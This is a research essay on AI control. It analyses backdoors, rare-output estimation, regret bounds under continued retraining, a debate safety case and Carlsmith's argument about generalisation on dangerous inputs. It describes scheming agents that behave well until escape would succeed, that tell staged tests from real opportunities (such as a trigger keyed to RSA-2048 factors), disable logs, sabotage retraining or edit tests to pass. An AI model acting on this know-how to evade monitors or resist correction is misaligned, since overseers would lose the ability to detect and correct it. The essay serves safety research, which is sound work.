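Instead of sampling from p, an engineer can write strange tickets of her own or examine the network's parameters, and either method might let her tell A from B. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models neither method will work. The paper considered a malicious developer who trains a classifier for a client and plants a backdoor in it, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs that carry a secret trigger.

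Their first result applies to any classifier. A tester with realistic computing power who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can't distinguish the backdoored model from the original. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, of the kind that make digital signatures hard to forge. Their second result applies even if the tester can see everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain learning algorithms that fit a model on top of randomly chosen features. With these, the developer can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and plant the backdoor only by tampering with the random numbers.

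The first result is stronger than the two-policy argument because the tester may choose any inputs, but weaker because a tester with unlimited computing power could try every input. Together the two results rule out an efficient test that works for every model, but not one that works for models from honest developers, since both results require someone to plant the backdoor deliberately. The second also doesn't cover the way developers train language models. As evidence about ordinary agents, the results therefore show only that some models exist that pass every efficient test and still misbehave on some inputs.

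### Estimating what a sample would miss

Even with an honest developer, n ordinary samples give little information about rates far below 1/n. A method that uses the inside of the network might do better, and ARC's plan to estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe depends on finding such a method. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a first test by two ARC researchers. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and random strings from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was the model predicting one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the next one. They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 strings and once in a billion. To learn the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings per distribution. Each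 estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find the event in most cases.

One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a second distribution that makes the event more common, then multiplies each hit by the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one. This is the same reweighting as in the density-ratio bound, with both distributions known. The other family, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, works without finding any input that triggers the event. Their main version records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the rare token.

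Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton are still more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a triggering input. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that yields a given hash is infeasible, but anyone can estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the output as random.

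Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same models and strings with a method that splits the path to the rare event into stages. Each stage is a higher level of an internal score that measures how close the network is to predicting the token. The method estimates the chance of reaching the first level, then the chance of reaching each later level from the one before it, and multiplies the results. They found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all their estimates, including the zeros, with a formula fitted to the true rates, but nobody would know the true rates for a deployed system. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's method was the least biased, although its errors varied more from token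 to token.

The best method depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method did best because of its bias. That penalty suits control better, because wrongly estimating a rate of zero is the most dangerous error there. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds on what a model will do with arbitrary prompts. One reason is that the method may count internal states that no text could produce, and another is that the true rates are themselves uncertain. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion strings contain only about four hits, so the standard error is nearly half the rate.

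*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates a network's expected output without sampling. The method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from one layer to the next in an MLP, a simple layered network. The paper's theorem covers average accuracy over networks with random weights, as the networks become very wide. A trained agent's weights are far from random, so it is unclear how much of this carries over.

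### Rare outputs on a single prompt

The agent's response to a ticket is partly random, so a violation can also be rare on one fixed input, and an engineer who audits each ticket once could easily miss it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse such requests. One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

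To estimate such rates, they made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, sampled from the copy, and reweighted the answers. This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the unsafe copy. They generate many answers in parallel from the original model, pausing at intervals to duplicate the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the total probability stays the same. They prove that the estimate is right on average however they group the partial answers. But it can still be zero in most runs, so a single zero is weak evidence that the event can't happen.

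Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries, but it did so in 19% of tries on the worst rewording. So even an exact rate for one prompt can be far from the rate for another prompt that means the same thing. These were harmful answers to users, not acts against the model's overseers, but any estimate made on a fixed list of inputs may also fail to hold when the inputs are reworded.

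### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Testing the same input repeatedly gives more information than a record of passes, because it shows how likely each input is to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this to forecast rare behaviours from small tests. It measured the probability that each query would produce the unwanted behaviour, then looked at how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

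One forecasting method takes the probability z that a query produces a dangerous response and converts it to the score −log(−log z), which rises with z. Results from the statistics of extreme values suggest that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores in a test and extends it. For example, a test with 1,000 queries shows how dangerous the worst 1% and 0.1% of queries are, and the line predicts how dangerous the worst 0.001% are, which matters in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

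In experiments on dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the question of control. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions for a model's job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing such an answer was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one.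 They caution that a model's choices on a questionnaire may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

The method needs audited tickets on which the agent has a small chance of misbehaving. Suppose the repair agent had a one in a thousand chance of switching off its logs on some audited tickets and a one in fifty chance on a few others. The company could rerun those tickets, extrapolate from the results and get a reasonable idea of what to expect from ten million tickets. But if the agent always switches off its logs when the disk is full and it has the credentials, and never does otherwise, the probability on every other ticket is zero and the company has nothing to extrapolate from. The same would be true of an agent with a hidden trigger.

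### Why these remain claims about a distribution

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they don't study what happens when the distributions differ. Angell and colleagues also made accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but they got those queries by splitting one collection at random. Wu and Hilton's rates apply to their eight kinds of random string. In each case the researchers fix the distribution or the prompt first, and their estimate covers inputs outside that choice no better than ordinary sampling does. A more efficient estimator can make θ much smaller than 3/n without changing R.

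Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a different distribution. They are concerned about a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. To catch such a model, developers could write a distribution that gives some probability, however small, to every input the model might meet, and then estimate the rate of catastrophe on that distribution. R would always be finite because no deployment input would have zero probability.

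There are about 10^148 ways to fill 100 characters from an alphabet of 30, so any distribution over such texts gives some of them a probability of 10^−148 or less. To rule out that a model always commits a violation on one of those texts, the estimated rate of violations would have to be below that text's probability. The estimators on Wu and Hilton's benchmark have been checked only down to about 10^−9. A real fault would probably affect a whole class of inputs rather than one exact text, and an estimate far above 10^−148 could then reveal it. But a wide distribution also contains a lot of nonsense, on which a model might do almost anything. Wu and Hilton add that catastrophe would therefore have to be defined so strictly that the model would not meet the definition by accident. Otherwise, cases such as an agent deleting its logs in response to gibberish would swamp the count.

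## What continued retraining adds

All these estimates start from a distribution fixed in advance. The company could instead keep grading the tickets that arrive and retraining the agent on them. Christiano argued in 2021 that this almost entirely solves the problem of distribution shift in low-stakes settings, which he defines as those where people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters in these settings, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

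When the tickets change in a low-stakes setting, the agent may do badly for a while, but its mistakes do little damage before the company retrains it on the new tickets. Nobody has to anticipate the difficult tickets. Christiano wanted to look for a good training objective without also having to ensure that a model follows it on inputs it has never seen. He accepted Shah's summary that low stakes is an assumption nobody expects to hold in practice, but one that gives researchers an easier problem to solve first.

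### The loss as a sum over decisions

The agent makes T decisions, and retraining takes effect after a delay of k decisions. With k = 100, the agent that handles ticket 1,000 has learned from the first 900. Here ρ, which stood for a comparison policy earlier, is the largest loss that any one decision can cause. Christiano's goal is for the agent's total loss to exceed that of an aligned model in its place by at most a constant times ρk√T.

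To reach it, he assigns the loss to individual decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the agent outputs y at step t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let y_t be the agent's actual output at step t, and y*_t the output the aligned model would give. The regret is then U_1(y*_1), the utility of having an aligned model from the start, minus U_T(y_T), the utility the company actually gets.

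The derivation depends on one identity:

U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t).

Both sides describe the same history, in which the real agent acts up to step t and the aligned model acts from then on. For three decisions, the separate losses add up to

[U_1(y*_1) − U_1(y_1)] + [U_2(y*_2) − U_2(y_2)] + [U_3(y*_3) − U_3(y_3)] = U_1(y*_1) − U_3(y_3),

because U_2(y*_2) cancels U_1(y_1), and U_3(y*_3) cancels U_2(y_2). The same cancellation works for any number of decisions:

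U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T) = Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)], summed from t = 1 to T.

The left side of one line in Christiano's post has the wrong sign, which would make a bad agent's regret negative. Each term in the sum is the regret from one decision and is at most ρ. So if the training objective measures U_t correctly, the total regret is the agent's accumulated training loss relative to the aligned model, which learning theory has bounds for.

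### Convex losses and neural networks

Without learning, the regret could be as large as ρT. The square root comes from a standard result about gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used in training. Suppose the loss is convex in the parameters, which means that on the straight line between two parameter settings it never rises above a straight line between its two end values. Let D be the distance from the starting parameters to some fixed comparison setting, G the steepest slope the loss can have, and η the size of the steps. Whenever the learner does worse than the comparison setting, convexity guarantees that the next step points partly towards that setting. The learner started only a distance D away, so it can't keep making up ground forever. Adding up the steps gives

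total regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

and choosing η = D/(G√T) makes the right side DG√T. Costlier decisions make the slope steeper, which brings in ρ, and the delay brings in k.

This proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. The bound holds for the sequence that occurred, even if the tickets change every week or an adversary chooses them. This improves on the density-ratio bound for a fixed distribution.

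But neural networks don't have convex losses, so for them Christiano has only an argument, not a proof. He reasons that if gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, it fails for aligned and unaligned models alike, so a bound relative to the best model that training can find would be enough. Anyone who proposes a way to align a model already has to explain why the aligned model isn't much harder to find than the unaligned one, and he thinks that explanation would provide most of what is needed to establish the bound. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with such a bound, and he was prepared to change his mind if other experiments weren't.

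A commenter doubted that the best learnable model is the right comparison. If the company would otherwise give the tickets to human contractors, it wants to know how much worse the agent is than the contractors, who may be better than any model training can find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) raises a related problem, that measuring performance against the best case doesn't separate beneficial results from harmful ones. An agent that loses 10% relative to an aligned model could still be well worth having, or could be worse than no agent.

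### How large the loss can be

Suppose each ticket is worth at most one unit, so ρ = 1, and the delay k is 100 tickets. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million tickets is up to 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units, or 10% of the million at stake. Over 100 million tickets, it is up to a million units, or 1%. The share lost over T tickets is at most k/√T, which is 100% or more for the first 10,000 tickets, so the bound guarantees nothing over that period.

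The bound also depends heavily on ρ. With a million units at stake over a million tickets, it becomes uninformative as soon as a single ticket can lose ten units, a hundred-thousandth of the total. If one decision can lose everything, ρ is a million and the bound allows a loss 100,000 times larger than the total at stake. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) makes the same observation about regret bounds in general, which usually assume a limit on the loss from any single action. That assumption fails where one action can be catastrophic.

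Where the assumption holds, retraining can greatly reduce the number of violations. After the permission change, the repair agent switched off its logs on one ticket in 100, or about 100,000 times in ten million tickets. With a delay of 100 tickets, it commits about one violation before retraining can have any effect. Even if it takes fifty such intervals to stop, it commits only about 50 violations.

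But this calculation assumes that the engineers see each violation and give it a low score, and the agent has just switched off the logs they would use to detect violations.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

Christiano's low-stakes argument assumes a form of control, because it requires that all the AI systems in the world together be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources from humans. When this condition holds, people can respond to any such attempt by continuing to collect data and retrain, which changes the systems' behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

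The guarantee from continued retraining assumes that the systems *cannot* take control. This is a fact about the setting, and it holds because of permissions, backups, locked-down networks and the limits of what the systems can do. The control guarantee is the claim that a system *will not* try to take control, which is a property of its policy. An agent that tries to switch off its logs every day breaks the control guarantee, even if the setting is low-stakes because another machine controls the logs and the attempts always fail. An agent that never touches the logs, even with full access to them, satisfies the guarantee whether or not the setting is low-stakes.

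In the discussion under *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Christiano had described a failure that retraining can't handle. The distribution changes, and the model decides that now is the time to dismantle the mechanism that was supposed to correct it. U_t is calculated as if an aligned model makes every later decision, and an aligned model would simply turn retraining back on, so by that measure the sabotage may do very little harm. The harm appears in the delay, k. If corrections never arrive, k has no limit, and so the bound has no limit either.

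Continued retraining may not turn an agent that cannot resist successfully into one that will not try. The company can keep the agent where its attempts fail and penalise every attempt until the attempts stop. This could well remove the habit of trying on every kind of ticket that occurs. But an agent might resist only when resistance would succeed, and a low-stakes setting contains no such occasions. Such an agent would never incur a penalty, and the regret bound would hold for it just as it would for an agent that never resists.

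Shah and Christiano both liked that low stakes are an assumption about the environment and not about the AI system. An assumption about the problem is harder to cheat with than one about the solution. Christiano added that the assumption doesn't help a training method that creates high stakes of its own. He conceded that the separation isn't perfect, since the utilities in his definition depend on the training procedure. Another commenter wondered whether assuming fixed low stakes would favour training methods that raise the stakes in the real world. The concern is reasonable, because retraining makes the agent more capable, and a more capable agent may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't.

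As of late 2026, OpenAI relies largely on restricting what its models can do during training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI limits their access because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI also concluded that sandboxing alone isn't enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which suggests that OpenAI isn't confident its training runs are low-stakes.

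The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports guidelines that include keeping transcripts of what agents do in write-once storage. This would prevent the repair agent from later altering the records that retraining needs, but it wouldn't help if the agent could stop the recording before it acted.

### Regret that falls due later

A regret bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs, so the less an agent has lost so far, the more it can still lose within the bound. For example, if the bound for the million tickets is 100,000 units and the agent has lost only 20,000 by ticket 900,000, the bound allows it to lose another 80,000 on the last 100,000 tickets.

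Wei Dai pressed Christiano on this in 2018. Dai first suggested that the bound could be made useful after deployment if developers got the model to commit all the permitted mistakes during training, so that little of the permitted loss remained. With a total permitted loss of order √T, the later loss would average only about 1/√T per decision, whatever the inputs. Christiano agreed with the mathematics but called the plan extremely infeasible. Developers don't know the exact bound, and they would have to find every mistake the model could make.

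Dai replied that a model whose regret is 1,000 below the bound could answer the next 1,000 questions incorrectly. Christiano also accepted this. He said you would have to ask 1,001 times to be sure of one good answer, which would probably still be a tiny part of the training. That helps with a task you can repeat until it succeeds, such as looking for a fault in a program, but not when each wrong answer is an act with consequences.

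Christiano illustrated the problem in an earlier post about such guarantees. He imagined a system that predicts as well as a human on average but is far better than any human at predicting some trivial detail. Each correct prediction of the detail makes up for one completely wrong prediction about something important. If there are fewer important predictions than trivial ones, the system can get every important one wrong and still match the human on average. His remedy was to compare the system with simple modifications of itself, such as a human who consults it but relies on ordinary judgment for important decisions. That team would do much better than the system alone, so the system's regret would be large. He found the remedy unsatisfying, and it still fails if the important decisions are so few that the total loss from them stays within the regret the guarantee allows.

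Dai's last question was about who would bear the consequences when the missing regret is incurred. Some agents in Christiano's plan learn from humans, and they could need more human feedback if their inputs change after deployment. Humans may be very slow compared with the AI systems, in which case developers would have to fall behind their competitors or continue without enough feedback to be safe. Christiano agreed that regret could be incurred in this way and said the same was true of any machine learning system, although an unaligned system can get its new training data directly from the world.

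Christiano was still fairly optimistic. If the plan could break every question down until humans answered only very simple ones, the agents that learned from humans might keep working on any distribution. Assuming that iterated amplification works at all, he put the chance of reducing the human's part to small questions, or removing it, at more than 50%. His optimism rests on a claim about generalisation on the simple questions, not on the regret bound, which he explicitly said gives no assurance for inputs outside the sequence the model trained on.

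### A safety case that relies on retraining

The most detailed use of the low-stakes argument is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The paper outlines one for an agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, let it use the machines freely for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. They worry that the agent will sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.

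People may be unable to judge such work directly, so the developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, and a model that imitates human judges decides small parts of the argument. In the sketch's version, one system breaks its case into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. If honesty is the best strategy in the debate, and training finds the best strategies, the agent will be wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.

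While the agent is in use, the systems debate every action it takes, and every k steps the developers retrain it with the same reward as before. The retraining is meant to correct an agent that meets new kinds of questions, or one that only pretended to be honest during its original training. A trained checker also debates the finished paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

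Buhl and colleagues give the resulting bound on regret as being of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first part is Christiano's bound. The second arises because debate is an imperfect objective, and it grows in proportion to T. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.01, each part reaches a million units at 100 million decisions. Further retraining can then bring the share lost closer to 1% but never below it.

The sketch assumes the worst about the remaining errors, which is that the agent may be scheming and may put them exactly where debate can't catch them. Safety then depends on sabotage requiring more bad actions than the agent can take in one run. Buhl and colleagues call the required number Z. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is one in 1,000, and sabotage takes 100 bad actions. The expected number of errors per run is ten, which would be safe if the errors were independent. But an agent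 that behaves perfectly in nine runs out of ten and commits 100 errors in the tenth has the same average. The agent wouldn't have to communicate between runs, since it could choose at random when to act. So the error rate has to hold within each run, and an average over all runs can't establish that.

The argument also requires a low-stakes setting. Buhl and colleagues think this is plausible because the datacentre has no outside connection, regular resets limit coordination, and the agent is assumed not to be extremely superhuman. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets. In a footnote, they add that the developers may also need evidence that the agent won't tamper with the deployment, for example by disabling online training. This makes the control guarantee, or something close to it, a premise of the argument again.

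Another weakness of retraining is that it can reinforce only what the agent tries. An agent might avoid good strategies, such as a counterargument it doesn't want humans to know about, so that training never rewards them. The sketch requires a guarantee against this, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get one. They think the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those systems, they suggest holding the debate on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them.

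The 2026 work on debate mostly addresses single steps of this argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees for a stronger kind of equilibrium than the earlier protocol offered. These guarantees bear on whether the game rewards honesty, but they don't cover what an agent could do to its overseers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should focus on what models can learn, since even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of very hard computational problems.

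*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and AI judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Its finding that weaker models did not correct their judgments is a warning for plans in which a model stands in for the human judge, although a stronger model, or one trained for the purpose, might do better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that training through debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task. The paper leaves the effect on scheming and deception to future work.

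*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for rarely treating safety as something to manage throughout a system's life. The debate sketch does cover deployment, but the criticism still applies to its stakes, which developers would have to reassess each time retraining made the agent more capable. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no known documented case of a frontier developer using such oversight protocols in production.

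### Failures in small pieces

Low-stakes settings can still go badly wrong. Christiano imagined a world so full of safeguards that any large change to infrastructure or government has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. No AI system could suddenly take over such a world. But if people can't understand what the systems are doing, the world can still deteriorate through a thousand small changes that nobody recognises as harmful.

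The patches that each make the company's code slightly harder to read are an example of this. Suppose the lost readability reduces the value of each patch by 0.05 units, and the engineers' scores don't reflect it. Over a million patches, the loss is 50,000 units. Retraining on those scores doesn't reduce the loss, and may increase it if patches that are hard to read pass the tests more often. Christiano's derivation avoids the problem by starting from an objective that measures U_t correctly. A commenter noted that this moves much of the difficulty to the training signal, which has to be right in every new situation, although the model no longer has to generalise to those situations unaided.

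People disagree about how much of that difficulty remains. One reader of Christiano's post later wrote that existing techniques, though far from a formal proof, were good enough to consider low-stakes alignment solved. That may be close to true where people can check the work. But *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* observes that in slightly misconfigured software training environments, AI systems often cheat, for example by editing the tests to always pass. Retraining rewards this cheating until engineers notice the fault and correct it, after which retraining works in their favour.

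Christiano suspected that a good objective would require some way of finding out what the model knows. A model that edits a test has some representation of having done so, and an objective that could use this representation would penalise the edit even if no engineer noticed it. He expected access to the model's knowledge to help outside low-stakes settings too, especially with a model that is waiting for a chance to turn on its overseers, because such a model also knows, in some sense, what is wrong.

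## Whether control requires claims about unfamiliar situations

A model that is waiting for a chance to turn on its overseers behaves well until the chance comes, so neither audits nor retraining need reveal it beforehand. This is the worry behind a common argument about control:

1. A real opportunity to escape oversight differs from anything in training.
2. Nobody can stage such an opportunity as a test without running the risk itself.
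3. A single violation may be irreversible.
4. So confidence in control rests on a claim about inputs that nobody has tried.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest version of this argument in a 2025 essay from his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?". He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a genuine option to escape human control. An input here is the AI's whole situation and history, not just the text it is reading. Developers train and test the AI on safe inputs, then rely on it to reject the option to escape when a dangerous input arises. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers who lose control of an AI can't correct the fault and try again.

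Suppose the company plans to put its repair agent in charge of the servers that hold its logs, the backups and the network rules. The agent could then copy itself to an outside machine and delete the evidence. It had no similar opportunity on any earlier ticket.

Carlsmith asks for less than the control guarantee, since he wants only that the AI behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. Even this requires the company to believe something about tickets it has never tried the AI on.

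### Dangerous inputs that look familiar

An AI's real opportunities to escape don't always look different from training. Carlsmith describes a lab that can monitor only some of an AI's work, where the monitored inputs look just like the unmonitored ones. An escape attempt would fail on the monitored inputs but might succeed on the others.

Suppose engineers watch a random tenth of the agent's server tickets and can block any command in them. If the agent can't tell which tickets are watched, it responds to both kinds in the same way, because π(x) depends only on x. The watched tickets are then a fair sample of the unwatched ones, where the danger lies, and the 3/n limit applies to both. After 100,000 watched tickets without a violation, the company can say that the other 900,000 probably contain at most about 27 violations, without needing a claim about generalisation. However, 27 chances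 of a successful escape would be far too many.

The argument is about opportunities that the agent can recognise as new. Developers can't avoid all of these because they can't, for example, show an AI a world in which somebody has cured cancer or invented nanotechnology. Familiar inputs also become dangerous as an AI grows more capable. Carlsmith points out that any long conversation with a sufficiently manipulative AI might be a risk, so developers can run fewer safe tests on a more capable AI.

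Novelty alone is a poor reason to expect a violation, though. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has never dealt with a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Nobody expects that meeting one will make the AI start worshipping a spaghetti monster. He then makes the example harder by adding a button that gives the AI more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Developers train the AI never to press it. They leave fans of several other teams out of training and check that the AI still doesn't press the button when it meets them. If it passes and isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is no special reason to think it will press the button when it meets a Dolphins fan.

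A real chance to take control might differ from familiar situations in a way that a football team doesn't. Power is useful for almost any goal, which is why Carlsmith worries more about escape than about arbitrary misbehaviour. Developers can study small, safe versions of the change, such as giving an agent one new permission, but he concedes that these may miss part of what matters. The evidence is also weaker if the AI knows which situations its developers can safely test, since it can wait to misbehave until it is in one they can't.

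Carlsmith also says he is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. This is compatible with the argument's conclusion, because his confidence is itself a claim about an untried situation. The example shows that such a claim can be well supported, in this case by long acquaintance with Bob and with people in general. Nobody has that kind of history with AI systems, but engineers can run one agent through millions of situations, changing a single detail at a time, which nobody can do with Bob. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to reach the point of trusting an AI of roughly human ability to refuse world domination more than one would trust a person to. But he adds that the AI's actual choice is what matters in the end, not how well it compares with people.

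### Staging the opportunity

The company could try to build a convincing copy of its server room, complete with logs, backups and network rules but disconnected from everything else, and put the agent in charge of it. It could also train the agent on thousands of such scenes, varying the temptation and the surrounding details. An agent that learns to behave well with small servers and with large ones will probably behave well with medium-sized ones. But every server room in training was fake, so a real one falls outside the range of the training examples.

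Whether a fake and a real opportunity count as the same input depends on what the agent can detect. Let θ_fake and θ_real be the agent's violation rates on the two kinds. Consider every possible method of telling them apart that needs no more computing power than the agent has. Suppose that none of these methods answers "real" more than d more often on real opportunities than on fakes. The agent's own behaviour is one such method, if a violation counts as the answer "real". So

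θ_real ≤ θ_fake + d.

If d is zero, a clean record on fakes is as good as a clean record on real opportunities, and the claim that nobody can safely stage a test is false. If d is 1, perhaps because the fake machines all have recognisable names, the record on fakes puts no limit on θ_real.

The difficulty is measuring d. Carlsmith suggests treating the ability to spot fakes as another capability to test. Developers could show the AI what looks like a button for taking over the world, without letting it press the button, and ask whether the button is real. A wrong answer shows that d is small only if the AI was trying to answer correctly, and an AI that hopes to escape has a reason to answer wrongly.

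Some signs of a real opportunity are also much easier to check than to fake. RSA-2048 is a very large published number that nobody has managed to factor, so testers can't produce its factors, though anyone could check a proposed pair by multiplying them. An AI that misbehaves only after seeing the correct factors would pass every test anyone can build today. Carlsmith credits this example to Christiano and adds that an AI can't simply wait for proof that it is living in the far future, because its overseers may also have the new technology by then, or much better safeguards.

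Fakes can still catch an agent that is less careful. If it mistakes 1% of fakes for real opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it gets through 1,000 of them without an attempt is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. It can reduce its mistakes by demanding stronger evidence before it acts, but then it will also pass up some real opportunities.

Broader training has two drawbacks. The further a scene departs from ordinary work, the easier it may be for the AI to recognise as a test, and the scenes that matter most depart furthest. A staged opportunity used in training also can no longer serve as evidence of how the AI would behave. Carlsmith distinguishes training against a method of detecting scheming, which is pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later, from using that method only to check the finished AI. Suppose a training process produces schemers 10% of the time, and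 a check catches 90% of them without ever flagging an honest agent. If the company discards each agent that fails and starts again, an agent that passes has only about a 1% chance of being a schemer. If the company instead trains each failing agent until it passes, and this teaches schemers to hide, the chance stays at 10%. Carlsmith admits that he has no precise model of how large the difference is in practice.

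Developers might avoid building scenes altogether by acting on the network's internals, which he compares to giving the AI a convincing hallucination. They could also add random noise to the network and see whether hidden tendencies come out. But he doesn't think anyone can count on staged opportunities to solve the problem. A sufficiently convincing fake would make a safe test, but nobody yet knows how to show that a fake would convince a model more capable than its testers.

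### Violations that cannot be undone

Most violations would probably do limited damage, and in a low-stakes setting all of them would. The argument requires only that some violations are irreversible and that the company can't tell in advance which opportunity will lead to an irreversible one.

The company may also learn less from the reversible cases than it hopes. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI may decline a real opportunity because it expects a better one later. A careful AI would therefore avoid the small violations that engineers could learn from. If it refuses to tamper with the logs for an hour's benefit, engineers can infer little about what it would do with permanent control of the servers.

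The company faces this problem repeatedly, because it creates new dangerous inputs each time it gives the agent more power or replaces it with a more capable version. If each such step had an independent 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over ten steps would be about 18%. The steps aren't independent, though, since one success is some evidence that the company's methods work, and a trustworthy agent can help test its successor.

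Carlsmith recommends keeping increases in an AI's capability separate from increases in its opportunities. Developers should make it more capable only while all its inputs are safe, then test the new version thoroughly before exposing it to dangerous inputs. He compares this to trusting a kind, honest person with a chance to rob you, which is riskier if you have just given them an untested drug that makes them more intelligent.

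He uses a similar comparison to answer a more extreme worry, that an AI would have to keep behaving well even after turning itself into a superintelligence. You can trust people not to take a drug without trusting them to stay kind after taking it. Likewise, if the company hasn't authorised the agent to rewrite itself, starting to do so is already a violation, so a guarantee that it never starts is enough. The company can then avoid some of the hardest predictions, but it still has to predict what the present agent will do when it first gets the chance to rewrite itself.

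### Whether malign failures must use trained machinery

Christiano had a reason to think that the untried cases are less mysterious than they seem. An agent that outwits its overseers has to plan competently, and a network becomes competent only through training. Training adjusts each parameter w according to

∂/∂w E[loss] = E[∂loss/∂w], with inputs drawn from p.

If part of the network has no effect on the output for any training input, the right side is zero for every parameter in that part. Training then does not improve that part, which stays about as capable as its random starting values made it. In a passage that opens the forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution*, Christiano concludes that a malign failure must use a path through the network that also runs during training, under different conditions.

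He gave the example of an alien civilisation that simulates human evolution to obtain mathematicians. The humans they extract solve every problem they are given, and the aliens, who see only the answers, conclude that humans always will. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they could escape. The reasoning that would lead them to escape is already present while they do mathematics.

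Shah doubted this at first. He took it to assume that an AI system won't generalise well beyond its training data, which he found plausible but wasn't confident about, especially for general intelligence. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that. He said a model can be intelligent on new inputs, but whatever makes it intelligent must have been doing something on the old ones. Shah accepted the clarification but had a separate doubt, which it doesn't settle. He saw no way to guarantee that tools for looking inside a model would show every possible failure in a form people could understand.

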